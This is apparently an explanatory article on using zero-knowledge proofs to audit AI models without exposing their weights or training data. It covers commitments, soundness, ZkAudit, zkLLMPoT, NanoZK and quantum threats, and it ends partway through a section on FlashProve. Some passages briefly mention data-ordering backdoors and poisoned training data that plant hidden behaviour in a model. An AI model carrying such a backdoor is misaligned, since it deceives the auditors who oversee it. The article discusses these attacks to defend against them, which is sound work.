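# Zero-knowledge proofs for auditing AI systems without exposing intellectual property: perfect hiding, computational soundness and witness indistinguishability

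## What a zero-knowledge proof promises in an AI audit

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic procedure that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The idea dates from 1985, but it remained theoretical for most of its history because a general-purpose version would have needed far too much computing. Since about 2010, the computation required has fallen so much that researchers now run such proofs on neural networks. This matters for auditing AI because an auditor often wants to check a claim about a model whose provider will not show the weights (the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour), the training data, or the reasoning text the model writes before an answer.

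Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, describe a financial institution that computes credit risk scores with a neural network and has to satisfy an auditing company that the scores come from the declared, approved model. The network is proprietary and was trained on sensitive data. Handing over the weights would let the auditor check the source of the scores but would reveal the network. If the auditor only tested the service from outside, the weights would stay secret, but the auditor could not know which model produced the scores. Scaramuzza and colleagues recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, which showed that engineers can program software to behave differently under audit than in use.

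The credit score is an example of what *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls verifiable inference, a proof that a particular model produced a particular output from a given input. Other systems prove that a provider carried out each step of training on particular data, or that the training had some property, such as adding a declared amount of privacy-protecting noise. In several designs, the provider must fix its secrets before it learns what the auditor will ask. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one, ZkAudit, in which auditors may later ask for the value of any function of the fixed data and weights. In *zkLLMPoT*, by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), the auditor chooses test sequences only after the trainer can no longer alter the model.

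### Statement, witness and relation

The provider is the prover, since it holds the secret and makes the claim, and the auditor is the verifier. Scaramuzza and colleagues assume nothing about the prover's honesty. They assume the verifier is "honest but curious", meaning that it follows the procedure but would learn more than it should if it could.

The statement, x, is the public claim, and the witness, w, is the private data that makes it true. The relation, R, is a fixed check that anyone holding both could run: R(x, w) equals 1 if the witness supports the statement and 0 if it does not. The prover's claim then always has the same form:

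there is a w such that R(x, w) = 1.

A toy credit model has two secret weights. It multiplies each of an applicant's two features by the corresponding weight and adds the results. The provider claims that an applicant with features 4 and 1 scores 14. The provider's witness is the pair of weights (3, 2), since 3·4 + 2·1 = 14.

As it stands, this claim is worthless. The weights (2, 6) also give 14, and so do (0, 14), so a provider with no approved model at all could invent a pair to suit any score it liked. The statement needs something that ties the provider to one set of weights in advance. A commitment does this: it is a short public value that fixes a secret without revealing it, and that its owner can open later. R now makes two checks, that the weights give 14 and that they are the weights inside the commitment. (Some statements still have several valid witnesses after such repairs. Whether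 the verifier can tell which one the prover used is a question about a separate property, witness indistinguishability.)

For a real network, R is the same kind of calculation, but much longer. Engineers rewrite the whole computation as a circuit, a list of additions and multiplications on whole numbers modulo a large prime. Some operations are neither additions nor multiplications, such as the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For ReLU, the prover instead shows that each use of the function matches a row in a table computed beforehand.

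### Completeness, soundness and knowledge

A proof system must be complete and sound, whether or not it also keeps anything secret. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that nobody can get a false statement accepted, except with very small probability. This probability isn't zero because the verifier chooses its questions at random, and a cheating prover may guess them. The formal definition in *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge* (Vadhan, 2007) requires only that the verifier accept true statements with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3. These thresholds are arbitrary, since repeating the procedure and taking the majority result reduces both error probabilities exponentially fast.

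Ordinary soundness guarantees only that a witness exists, which is sometimes not enough. In *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, Thaler (2022) gives the example of Alice, who publishes the hash of a password (the output of a function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse) and later wants to show that she is the person who published it. Alice has to prove that she knows a password with this hash, because every possible hash may well have a matching password, and proving that one exists would then give no evidence that she published the hash.

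An AI provider can be in Alice's position. If a commitment hides its contents perfectly, it could in principle be opened to any possible model, so the claim "an opening to a compliant model exists" is true of every commitment. The auditor therefore needs knowledge soundness, which means that a prover who convinces the verifier must possess a valid witness. Cryptographers make "possess" precise by requiring an extractor, an algorithm that can run the prover, rewind it to an earlier point, run it again with different questions, and compute a witness from the answers. An auditor in a real exchange cannot rewind the provider, so the extractor's existence does not endanger the secret.

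### The simulator

Zero knowledge is harder to define, because "learns nothing more" seems to require a list of everything a verifier might learn. The definition avoids this by using a forgery. Quisquater, Guillou and Berson's *How to Explain Zero-Knowledge Protocols to Your Children* explains the idea with a story about a cave. The entrance forks into two passages that look like dead ends, but a hidden door connects them and opens at a magic word. Mick Ali knows the word and wants to prove it on television without letting anyone hear it. He walks down one passage, out of sight. A reporter then comes to the fork, flips a coin to choose a passage, and calls out which one Mick must come out of. They film this forty times and Mick never fails. Someone who didn't know the word would succeed each time with probability 1/2, and all forty times with a probability of about one in a trillion.

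A rival network also wants the story, but Mick refuses to take part, so its reporter hires an actor who looks like him. The actor does not know the word and comes out on the wrong side in about half the scenes. The reporter cuts those scenes and keeps filming until he has forty good ones. When the two tapes end up in court, the judges cannot tell them apart.

Suppose someone had a method for extracting the magic word, or any hint of it, from the genuine tape. The method would have to work on the forged tape too, since otherwise it could be used to tell the tapes apart. But the forgers never had the word, so their tape contains nothing to find. The argument therefore covers every kind of leak without listing any. The forger is the simulator, an efficient algorithm that receives the statement but not the witness and produces what the verifier would have seen. The verifier could have computed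 alone, by running the simulator first, anything it can compute after a real exchange.

The first reporter had chosen the sides himself, on the spot, and knew that nobody had cut the film, so he still had good reason to believe Mick. The court had only the recording, so it could not check either fact. Thaler makes the same point about interactive proofs in general: a transcript may not convince a third party, who cannot know whether the prover knew the questions in advance.

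Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) gave the original definition in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, along with an arithmetic protocol of the same shape. The prover wants to show that a number y is a square modulo n. Nobody knows a fast way to find the root when n is large and its factors are secret. As a small example, let n = 35 and y = 29. The prover's secret is s = 8, since 8² = 64 leaves 29 when divided by 35. In each round the prover picks a random r, say 3, and sends u = r² = 9. The verifier then tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the prover sends r, and the verifier checks that 3² = 9. If it lands tails, the prover sends r·s = 24, and the verifier checks that 24² and u·y leave the same remainder when divided by 35. Both leave 16, so the check succeeds.

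All the definitions can be read off this exchange:

- A prover with a root can answer either way, which gives completeness.
- If y had no square root, u and u·y could not both have one, so a cheat fails at least half the time and survives m rounds with probability at most 1/2^m.
- An extractor that winds the prover back after u = 9 and gets both answers, 3 and 24, divides one by the other and has the secret, 8.
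- A simulator without the secret guesses the coin first. For tails it picks an answer, say 2, and works backwards to the u that makes the check succeed, which is 11, because 11·29 = 319 leaves 4. If the verifier then asks for heads, the simulator throws the attempt away and starts again, like the rival reporter.

The simulated u is a random square modulo 35 whichever question the simulator guessed, so even a verifier who breaks the rules cannot detect the guess and choose the other question. The simulator therefore needs two attempts per round on average.

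### How much computing power each guarantee withstands

In the squares protocol, the forged records have exactly the same distribution as the genuine ones. This is the strongest of three forms of zero knowledge. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a judge who receives samples and must say whether they are real or simulated. In the perfect form, the two distributions are equal, so the judge cannot tell them apart with any number of samples or any amount of time. In the statistical form, the distributions differ so slightly that a judge with a feasible number of samples cannot tell them apart, even with unlimited time. The paper's example compares random strings of a fixed length with the same strings after "all zeros" is removed and "all ones" is made twice as likely. At a length of 100, no realistic number of samples would expose the change. In the computational form, the distributions may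 differ a great deal, but no judge with feasible time and samples can make use of the difference.

Soundness also comes in different strengths. *Sorting out zero-knowledge* (Brassard and Crépeau, 1990) proposed keeping the word "proof" for protocols in which even a prover with unlimited computing power cannot get a false statement accepted, except by a lucky guess. If the verifier's confidence rests on an assumption, typically that the prover cannot solve some hard problem, the protocol is an argument and its soundness is computational. In an argument system, false statements do have "proofs" that the verifier would accept, but finding one takes more computing power than anyone has.

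The main reason to settle for an argument is that perfect zero-knowledge proofs probably don't exist for the hardest problems in NP. NP is the class of statements with a witness that a computer can check quickly, so it includes every audit claim of the form above. Results by Fortnow and by Boppana, Håstad and Zachos imply that a perfect zero-knowledge proof for any of these hardest problems would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, which complexity theorists think very unlikely. Perfect zero-knowledge arguments do exist for all statements in NP. With an argument, the auditor's confidence in the result depends on a computational assumption, but the provider's secrecy does not.

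Brassard and Crépeau add that a verifier can keep the transcript and work on it for years, while a prover who wants to cheat in a live exchange has to break the hard problem before the next question is due. An algorithm that took months on a supercomputer would therefore expose a secret that had only computational protection, but would not help a prover cheat during an interactive argument. This is a reason for a company whose weights will still be valuable in five years to prefer perfect or statistical zero knowledge.

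The claim that a system "uses zero-knowledge proofs" is ambiguous because there are many kinds. Block (2026), in the university lecture notes *CS 594*, counts roughly 24, which differ in the strength of zero knowledge (three levels), the strength of soundness (two levels), whether they protect against dishonest verifiers or only honest ones, and whether they allow for what the verifier knew beforehand. Block says people usually mean only computational zero knowledge and computational soundness with an honest verifier. The allowance for earlier knowledge matters in an audit because the auditor may already have queried the model or kept records of last year's inspection, and the provider needs assurance that a new proof adds nothing to what the auditor already knows.

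### Commitments

Commitments also have two security properties, hiding and binding. Vadhan compares a commitment to a locked box: the sender puts a message inside, hands over the box, and later supplies the key. Hiding means that the receiver learns nothing about the message while the box is locked. Binding means that the sender cannot open one box to two different messages. Either property can hold against unlimited computing power, but not both. If hiding is perfect, the box is consistent with every message, so a key exists for each one, and a sender with unlimited computing power could find any of them. Perfect hiding therefore allows only computational binding, which holds against senders with limited computing power.

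Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, used boxes of this kind to show that every statement in NP has a zero-knowledge proof, provided secure encryption exists. Any NP statement can be translated into the question of whether the points of some network can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour, so a protocol for that question is enough. The prover shuffles the colours at random and locks each point's colour in a separate box. The verifier names one line, and the prover opens the boxes at its two ends. An honest prover reveals two different colours, but the shuffle makes them a random pair, so the verifier learns nothing about the colouring. A cheating prover must have at least one line whose ends fail this check. If the network has 100 lines, the cheat can escape detection in one round with probability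 up to 99 per cent, but the chance of escaping a thousand rounds, each with a new shuffle and new boxes, is at most about one in 23,000. Modern systems are far more efficient, but they also make the prover fix everything before random questions determine what the verifier checks.

In the credit case, the commitment is a hash of a bundle containing the compiled circuit, the weights and the lookup tables. Any change to the bundle changes the hash and invalidates earlier proofs. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that the scheme replaces trust in the provider's honesty with trust in the soundness of the cryptography and the integrity of the binding between hash and bundle. The proofs cover only the committed bundle, so a dishonest institution could still run a different model for its customers.

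### From a conversation to a single message

The protocols described so far are interactive, so an auditor must be present to send random challenges. The Fiat–Shamir transform removes this requirement. The prover hashes its first message and uses the output in place of the auditor's challenges. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the answers, so the auditor, the regulator and a court can all check the same message. The auditor also sends nothing, so it cannot use crafted questions to extract secrets.

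Generating the questions from a hash also gives a cheating prover time to make many attempts. In the squares protocol, a cheat facing forty live questions has one chance in a trillion of passing. With a hash, the cheat can try a trillion first messages in private and send only the one that works, so designers have to make the odds of a lucky guess far smaller. Security also depends on the hash output being as unpredictable as real coin flips. Mittelbach and Venturi (2016), in *Fiat–Shamir for Highly Sound Protocols is Instantiable*, note that the known security proofs treated the hash as a random oracle, an idealised function that answers every new input with fresh random bits. No real hash function does this, and cryptographers have built protocols that become insecure when a real hash function replaces the oracle.

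Most AI audit systems produce a zkSNARK, a zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. Thaler explains that "succinct" means the proof is short, "non-interactive" means it is a single message, and "of knowledge" means it shows that the prover has a witness as well as that the statement is true. "Argument" is a technical term meaning that soundness is computational. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested a network of about 7,800 parameters on a public credit dataset. Producing a proof took 0.74 seconds on a workstation, checking it took 0.15 seconds, and the proof was about 21 kilobytes. Their proof system relies on the difficulty of a problem that a large quantum computer could solve, which they accept because the proof has to stand for only five to ten years.

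### What the auditor still learns

Zero knowledge hides the witness, but not the statement or the fact that it is true, which the proof is meant to convey. Brassard and Crépeau point out that a prover with limited computing power also reveals that it knows why the statement is true. In the credit case, the institution hands over the proof, the key for checking it, and two public values: the commitment to the model and a hash that fixes the list of approved inputs. The relation is also public, because the auditor has to know what was checked. For a neural network, the relation normally reveals the number and size of the layers.

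Anything that can be deduced from public statements is also public. Suppose the toy provider proves that features 4 and 1 score 14, and the next day proves, under the same commitment, that features 1 and 1 score 5. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that three times the first weight is 9. The auditor can now work out that the weights are 3 and 2, even though each proof was perfectly zero-knowledge.

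## Committing to secret weights and training data: ZkAudit and zkLLMPoT

The commitment in the credit example fixes a finished model. An auditor may also want to know about the training data, for instance whether it included a photographer's pictures. A commitment to the weights alone cannot settle this, because it does not connect the weights to any particular data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduces ZkAudit, a system in which the provider commits to the training data as well as the weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights.

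Waiwitlikhit and colleagues considered three other ways to run such an audit. The provider could publish the data, the weights and the random seed so that anyone could repeat the training, but this would reveal its trade secrets. It could open its records to an outside auditor, if both sides could find one they trusted with those secrets. Or the parties could use multi-party computation, which lets several participants compute jointly on data they keep from one another. They estimate that, for versions that withstand dishonest participants, training an eight-layer image network would require sending up to five petabytes of data, or about $450,000 in network fees.

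### How ZkAudit ties a model to its data

ZkAudit begins with a proof of training:

1. The provider commits to each training example separately, sorts the commitments as a dictionary sorts words, and publishes the list.
2. The provider uses a public source of random bits to fix the order in which training will go through the examples.
3. The provider trains the network, starting from random weights or from a public pre-trained model, and produces zkSNARKs showing that it calculated every step correctly.
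4. The provider publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

After that, a user can send an audit function F, which may be any computable function of the data and the weights. The provider computes F and publishes the result with another proof. The relation for this proof includes the hashing of the weights, so the provider cannot answer with a model other than the one it trained. The provider can still decline a request, and would presumably decline an F that outputs the training data.

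Step 2 uses a random order to guard against a known attack in which a dishonest trainer arranges the examples so that the finished model behaves differently on inputs of the trainer's choice. Nobody can detect the change by inspecting the model.

Most of the technical work went into step 3. In each training step, the provider runs the network on a few examples, calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. A circuit works only with whole numbers, so the provider multiplies all fractions by a scale factor and rounds. Suppose the scale factor is 1,000 and a weight should move by 0.0009, which is nine tenths of a unit. If the circuit rounds down, the weight never moves. ZkAudit therefore rounds to the nearest whole number. To prove that b is a/c rounded in this way, the provider shows that

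2a + c = 2c·b + r, with r at least 0 and less than 2c.

For 7/4 this becomes 18 = 8·2 + 2, so b is 2, whereas rounding down would give 1. In a test on three image networks, rounding down lowered accuracy by between 9.6 and 11.3 percentage points.

Softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, also required careful handling of rounding. Suppose two classes have exponentiated scores of 1/2 and 1, so their probabilities should be 1/3 and 2/3. At a scale factor of 1,000, the circuit holds 500 and 1,000, which sum to 1,500. Dividing each value by this sum and rounding gives 0 and 1, which loses the probabilities. ZkAudit multiplies each value by 1,000 again before dividing, and gets 333 and 667.

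With these repairs, the trained models lose little accuracy. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues fine-tuned MobileNet, a small image network, on three datasets. Its accuracy was 38.5 per cent on pictures of 23 skin diseases, compared with 39.0 per cent after ordinary training. On flowers the figures were 79.7 and 80.4 per cent, and on cars 49.8 and 50.4 per cent. A recommender system trained on film ratings showed no measurable decline.

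Proving is slow, however. For the full-sized MobileNet, a proof of one training step on one image took 47.5 seconds at a scale factor of 4,096 and 328 seconds at 32,768, the precision used for the accuracies above. Checking either proof took about ten milliseconds. Proving a whole training run cost as little as $282 in rented computing if the provider accepted an accuracy loss of up to one percentage point.

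### The audits and their prices

In the censorship audit, a user suspects that a platform ranks some item lower than its own recommender system would. The provider draws random items and proves how the suspected item ranks among them. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples are enough to estimate the rank to within ε with probability 1 − δ. For 90 per cent confidence, this gives 600 samples at a precision of five percentage points and 14,979 at one point. On the film recommender, these audits cost $0.42 and $10.59, and the actual errors were 1.1 and 0.1 points.

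For a copyright audit, the provider proves that the features of every training image differ sufficiently from those of the rightsholder's image. On the flower dataset, which has 1,020 training images, this cost $108, or about ten cents an image. An audit of demographic balance in the training data cost the same. The most expensive audit measured how the recommendations would have changed if the training inputs had been different. The provider trains the model twice and proves both runs, which cost $8,456. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare this with the $13 million average cost of a financial audit for an S&P 500 company. The comparison favors ZkAudit, since the audited model was a small network trained on about 900,000 ratings.

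ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against poisoned data. A provider that plants harmful examples in the dataset, commits to them and trains on them correctly will still produce valid proofs. The auditor also needs separate evidence that the inputs to an audit are genuine, because a valid proof does not establish this.

The number of proofs also affects soundness, because a cheat has to forge only one to insert a false training step. Cryptographers measure security in bits, and 100 bits means an attack takes about 2¹⁰⁰ operations. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues calculate that a training run of millions of steps loses about 25 bits, so the proof system and the hash function each need 125 bits for the whole to have 100. The proof system they use, halo2, has 128.

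### zkLLMPoT: proving a score instead of the training

Proving that a model was trained correctly takes more computation with every training step, which makes such proofs impractical for language models. Kaizen, another proof-of-training system, needs 882 seconds per step for an image network with ten million parameters. Liang and colleagues avoid the problem in zkLLMPoT by leaving training out of the claim being proved, although the name stands for "zero-knowledge proof of training". Their trainer proves only that the committed weights achieve a certain score on text the auditor has chosen.

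By default, the score is the loss that developers minimise in training. At each position in the text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. If a model gave the right token a probability of 1/2 at one position and 1/4 at the next, its total loss is ln 2 + ln 4, or about 2.08. The auditor first fixes the scoring rule and a range of acceptable values. The trainer then commits to the weights before seeing the test text, so it cannot tune the model to the test. Finally, the auditor reveals the text and the trainer proves the score.

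The same procedure works with other scoring rules. The auditor can check fairness by comparing the model's loss on texts about two groups of people. An unusually low loss on a single passage suggests that the model memorised it. The auditor can also score the model on requests that it should refuse.

A good score is direct evidence of what the weights can do, but only indirect evidence of how they were produced. A company that copied its weights from a competitor would pass as easily as one that trained them. The score can still expose a false claim of specialised training. Liang and colleagues cite published experiments in which further training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, so a threshold between these values would separate the adapted model from the original. They add that the auditor would have to recalibrate the threshold for every new task.

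To prove the score, the trainer has to prove a very large number of multiplications, and it does so by a method called sumcheck. The toy credit model shows how sumcheck works. Its secret weights are 3 and 2, the applicant's features are 4 and 1, and the claim is that 3·4 + 2·1 = 14. The provider draws a straight line through the weights, W(t) = 3 − t, which equals 3 at t = 0 and 2 at t = 1. The line through the features is X(t) = 4 − 3t. The provider sends the product of the two lines,

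p(t) = 12 − 13t + 3t².

The auditor checks that p(0) + p(1) = 12 + 2 = 14. It then picks a random t, say 5, and checks that p(5), which is 22, equals W(5)·X(5) = (−2)·(−11). A provider who claimed a score of 15 would have to send a different quadratic, and two different quadratics agree at at most two values of t. In zkLLMPoT the auditor picks t from about 2²⁵⁵ numbers, so the chance of picking one of those two values is negligible.

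For longer lists of numbers, the two parties repeat this in rounds, and each round halves the list. They work backwards through the network from the score to the text, turning each claim about a layer's output into claims about its weights and its input, which is the previous layer's output. At the end, the auditor checks the claims about the text against the text it chose. The remaining claims, such as W(5) = −2, are about the secret weights, and the auditor has to check them against the commitment.

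To keep the weights secret, the trainer masks each such polynomial with random terms. Otherwise, anyone who knows X could divide p by it and recover W. The commitment also has to hide its contents.

Liang and colleagues give proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for four models with between 1.1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These figures are for a text of 512 tokens on one Nvidia A100 processor. Checking a proof takes less than half a second, and the proofs for the four smaller models are 17 to 20 megabytes long. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds for these models, but the trainer has to do it only once. The largest model tested has 104 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its proof takes only 8.3 times as long. Softmax takes up more than half of the proving time for the four smaller models.

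Nobody has yet timed a complete proof of this kind. Liang and colleagues timed each type of operation separately on synthetic numbers, then estimated the total from how often each model performs each operation. A full proof for a trained model may well take longer. Their comparison with Kaizen and ZkAudit needs care because those systems prove steps of training, while zkLLMPoT proves a single evaluation.

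### Pedersen commitments

zkLLMPoT commits to weights with a method that Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, described for distributing a secret among several people. It uses powers of a fixed number g modulo a prime. Modulo 23, the powers of g = 2 are

2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1,

after which they repeat. There are eleven of them, so 2 has order 11, and exponents count modulo 11.

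A provider could commit to a secret m by publishing gᵐ. The eleven possible secrets give eleven different results, so the provider can never change its mind. For a large prime, nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to get from gᵐ back to m, which is the discrete logarithm problem. But an auditor who suspects a particular m can compute gᵐ and compare. Pedersen prevents this by multiplying by a random power of a second number, h:

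C = gᵐ·hʳ.

The provider keeps both m and r secret, and reveals them to open the commitment. In the small example, let h = 3, which also has order 11. To commit to m = 5, the provider picks r = 4 and computes 2⁵·3⁴. The remainder after dividing by 23 is 16, so C = 16.

The pair (7, 1) gives the same commitment, since 2⁷·3 also leaves 16. In fact every possible secret has exactly one r that leads to 16:

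| m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 6 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 |

For any C and m, exactly one r works, because hʳ must equal C divided by gᵐ and the powers of h pass through each of the eleven values once. If the provider picks r at random, C is equally likely to be any of the eleven values, whatever m is. The commitment is therefore perfectly hiding, meaning that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could draw up the whole table and know no more about m than before.

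The same table shows what binding depends on. Suppose the provider finds both openings, (5, 4) and (7, 1). Then

g⁵·h⁴ = g⁷·h, so h³ = g².

If h = gᵃ, this means that 3a = 2 modulo 11, and so a = 8. Indeed 2⁸ = 256, which leaves 3. For any two openings (m, r) and (m′, r′), the same steps give

a = (m − m′)/(r′ − r), modulo the order of g.

Anyone who can open one commitment in two ways can therefore compute the discrete logarithm of h to the base g, so the commitment is binding as long as computing that logarithm is infeasible. Pedersen requires that nobody knows the logarithm at the start, and suggests that either a trusted centre choose g and h or the participants choose them together by coin-tossing. If the provider could choose h itself, it could pick a = 8, set h = g⁸, and open every commitment to any value it liked.

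Pedersen commitments have another property that suits neural networks. Multiplying two of them gives a commitment to the sum of the secrets, and the random exponents add up in the same way. Let the toy credit provider commit to its weight 3 with r = 5, which gives 12, and to its weight 2 with r = 6, which gives 18. To check the score for features 4 and 1, the auditor computes 12⁴·18, which leaves 4. The provider announces the score, 14, and the combined random exponent, 4·5 + 6 = 26, which is 4 modulo 11. The auditor confirms that 2¹⁴·3⁴ also leaves 4. It has checked the score without seeing either weight. The combined exponent gives nothing further away, because the score and the two commitments already determine it. (With numbers this small, the provider could also have claimed a score of 3, since 3 and 14 are the same modulo 11. In a real system the order is about 2²⁵⁵.)

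Sumcheck left over the claim that W(5) = −2. W(5) is a sum of the same kind, −4·3 + 5·2, so the auditor can compute a commitment to it from the commitments to the weights. zkLLMPoT arranges the weights in a large rectangle and makes one commitment for each row, with a separate g for every column and a fresh random exponent for every row. Liang and colleagues warn that without the random exponent, an auditor who guessed the weights in a row could confirm the guess by recomputing the row's commitment. Such a guess is realistic because each weight takes relatively few values after rounding.

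zkLLMPoT therefore hides the weights perfectly, while its soundness depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. Liang and colleagues calculate that a cheating prover could succeed by guessing alone with a probability below 2⁻²⁰⁹. They put the risk from the computational assumptions at about 2⁻¹²⁷, which is far larger and so accounts for nearly all the auditor's remaining risk.

### Why perfect secrecy costs perfect soundness

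No commitment scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. If a commitment C to m is exactly as likely to result from another message m′, some random value r′ must turn m′ into C. A sender with unlimited time can find r′ by trying every value, then claim to have committed to m′.

A designer has to choose which party to protect unconditionally. Pedersen notes that Paul Feldman had made the opposite choice in an earlier scheme, where even a sender with unlimited computing power could not cheat, but the secret was safe only while a certain function remained hard to invert.

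Complete proofs face a similar limit, since perfect zero-knowledge proofs for all of NP would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. Fortnow proved the main step of this result in *The Complexity of Perfect Zero-Knowledge*.

The squares protocol shows how the argument works. Its simulator guesses the verifier's coin flip in advance. If it guesses heads, it sets u to a random square, and if it guesses tails, it sets u to a random square divided by y. When y is a square, u is a random square either way, so nobody can tell which guess the simulator made. When y is not a square, u is not a square for tails, so someone with unlimited computing power can work out the guess from u. This gives a way to prove that y is not a square. The verifier runs the simulator in private, shows the prover u, and asks which coin the simulator guessed. If y were a square, the prover could only guess, and would be right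 twenty times in a row with a probability of about one in a million.

Fortnow proved that this always works. If a kind of statement has a perfect zero-knowledge proof, or even a statistical one, then its negation has a short interactive proof. If every statement in NP had a statistical zero-knowledge proof, there would be a short interactive proof that a given network has no valid three-colouring, and likewise for the negation of every other NP statement. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos had shown that this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its second level. The hierarchy is an infinite series of classes of problems that starts with NP, and complexity theorists believe that each level contains problems that the lower ones do not.

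Fortnow points out that the theorem concerns provers with unlimited computing power. It therefore does not rule out Brassard and Crépeau's perfect zero-knowledge arguments, in which the auditor accepts computational soundness.

### Commitments that a guess can open

ZkAudit commits with hashes instead of Pedersen's method. A hash function is hard to reverse, but that alone does not hide a secret with few possible values. Suppose a provider commits to the verdict of an internal safety test by publishing the hash of either "pass" or "fail". However strong the hash function is, an auditor can hash both words and see which one matches.

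Lists of training examples have the same weakness. If the provider published a plain hash of every image, a photographer could hash her own picture and search the list for it without the provider agreeing to an audit. ZkAudit therefore requires a commitment scheme that hides as well as binds. For the weights, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues specify a salt, a random string that the provider hashes together with the secret. With a salt of 128 random bits, the auditor with two words to test would need up to 2¹²⁹ attempts. The hiding is still only computational, unlike that of a Pedersen commitment, and the security proof treats the hash function as a random oracle.

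*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) is a system for proving that a provider ran a particular language model on a given input. It divides the proof into one part per layer of the network and links neighbouring parts by a hash of the numbers that pass between them. In the simple version of the design, the provider hashes these hidden numbers without a salt. Wang shows that the hashes conceal the numbers only if the numbers have enough min-entropy, a measure of unpredictability, given everything the attacker already knows, and states exactly how much is needed.

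Min-entropy measures how hard a secret is to guess at the first attempt. If the most likely value has probability p, the min-entropy is log₂(1/p) bits. A verdict that is equally likely to be "pass" or "fail" has one bit, but one that is "pass" nine times out of ten has only about 0.15 bits. Wang requires the min-entropy to grow faster than the logarithm of the security parameter, so in effect an attacker would need more guesses than any feasible computation could make.

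Wang adds that the hidden numbers meet the condition whenever the user's prompt is unpredictable enough. But in an audit, the auditor may have written the prompt, which leaves only the weights unknown. An auditor who suspected that the provider was secretly running a publicly available model could run that model on the same prompt with the same rounding, hash the numbers between two layers, and look for a match.

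The full version of NanoZK removes the condition on the numbers between layers. The provider makes a Pedersen-style commitment to them, with a fresh random exponent, and then hashes the commitment. Since the commitment has the same distribution whatever the numbers are, guessing them no longer helps. The weights still have their own hash, which identifies the model. Wang's theorem shows only that the proof adds nothing to what this hash, the prompt and the answer already reveal.

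### What a quantum computer would change

A large quantum computer could quickly calculate discrete logarithms using Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm. This would affect the two parties to a Pedersen commitment very differently.

In the small example, the computer would find that h = g⁸, so g = h⁷. A provider that had committed to 5 with r = 4 could then open the commitment as 0. It would replace g⁵ with h³⁵ and add the exponents to get 35 + 4 = 39, which is 6 modulo 11, the entry under 0 in the table above. An auditor with the same computer would still learn nothing about the committed value from the commitment, because every m would have exactly one matching r. The weights in old commitments would therefore remain secret, but the provider could fake any new opening.

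All users of a system normally share the same g and h, so one successful discrete logarithm calculation would break the binding of every commitment made with them, however many there are. ZkAudit would also be vulnerable, even though it uses hashes. In the version that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested, the proof system relies on a public list made from the powers of a secret random number, which more than 75 participants generated jointly so that no one would know it. Computing a single discrete logarithm would reveal the number, and anyone who knew it could forge proofs.

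An auditor who checked a proof before such machines existed could still rely on it, given reliable evidence of the date, because the provider could not have forged it at the time. Without that evidence, a court that received the same file years later could not tell a genuine proof from a forged one.

No quantum computer is yet large enough to compute discrete logarithms on the curve that secures Bitcoin, a group of about 2²⁵⁶ elements, but estimates of the required size have fallen quickly. Google's researchers calculated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits would suffice. SecurityWeek put the earlier figure at roughly ten million. Häner, Tripier and colleagues, in *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* (2026), describe a design by the company IonQ that would need 20,000 qubits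 and 26 days. The French company Alice & Bob estimated about 29,600 qubits of a special type and 62 minutes, according to InternetUA's *Вчені оцінили злом криптографії біткоїна квантовим компʼютером в 62 хвилини* (2026).

NanoZK uses a curve about the same size as Bitcoin's, so these estimates should roughly apply to it. The curve in zkLLMPoT has longer coordinates, which would make the attack somewhat harder. An auditor who wants to run new queries on a committed model ten years from now has good reason to ask for a commitment whose binding does not depend on discrete logarithms.

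## Proving which model gave a response: FlashProve

zkLLMPoT lets an auditor score a committed model, but the provider could still answer its customers with a different one. A routing service might substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker who controlled the server might alter the replies. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a system meant to expose such substitutions. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built it with cryptographers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The provider commits to its weights once, then attaches to a response a zkSNARK showing that the committed weights produced it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes the company as calling the work "intermediate progress".

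### From a forward pass to equations

A language model chooses each token by running a forward pass. It turns the text so far into lists of numbers, multiplies them by matrices of weights in each layer, and outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary.

A proof needs a forward pass to have exactly one correct result, but the floating-point arithmetic that models normally use doesn't guarantee this. A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions matters. With three digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 is lost to rounding, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A GPU may add in a different order depending on which other requests it is handling. If this changes a token, every later token changes too, as Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable*, a paper on a competing system.

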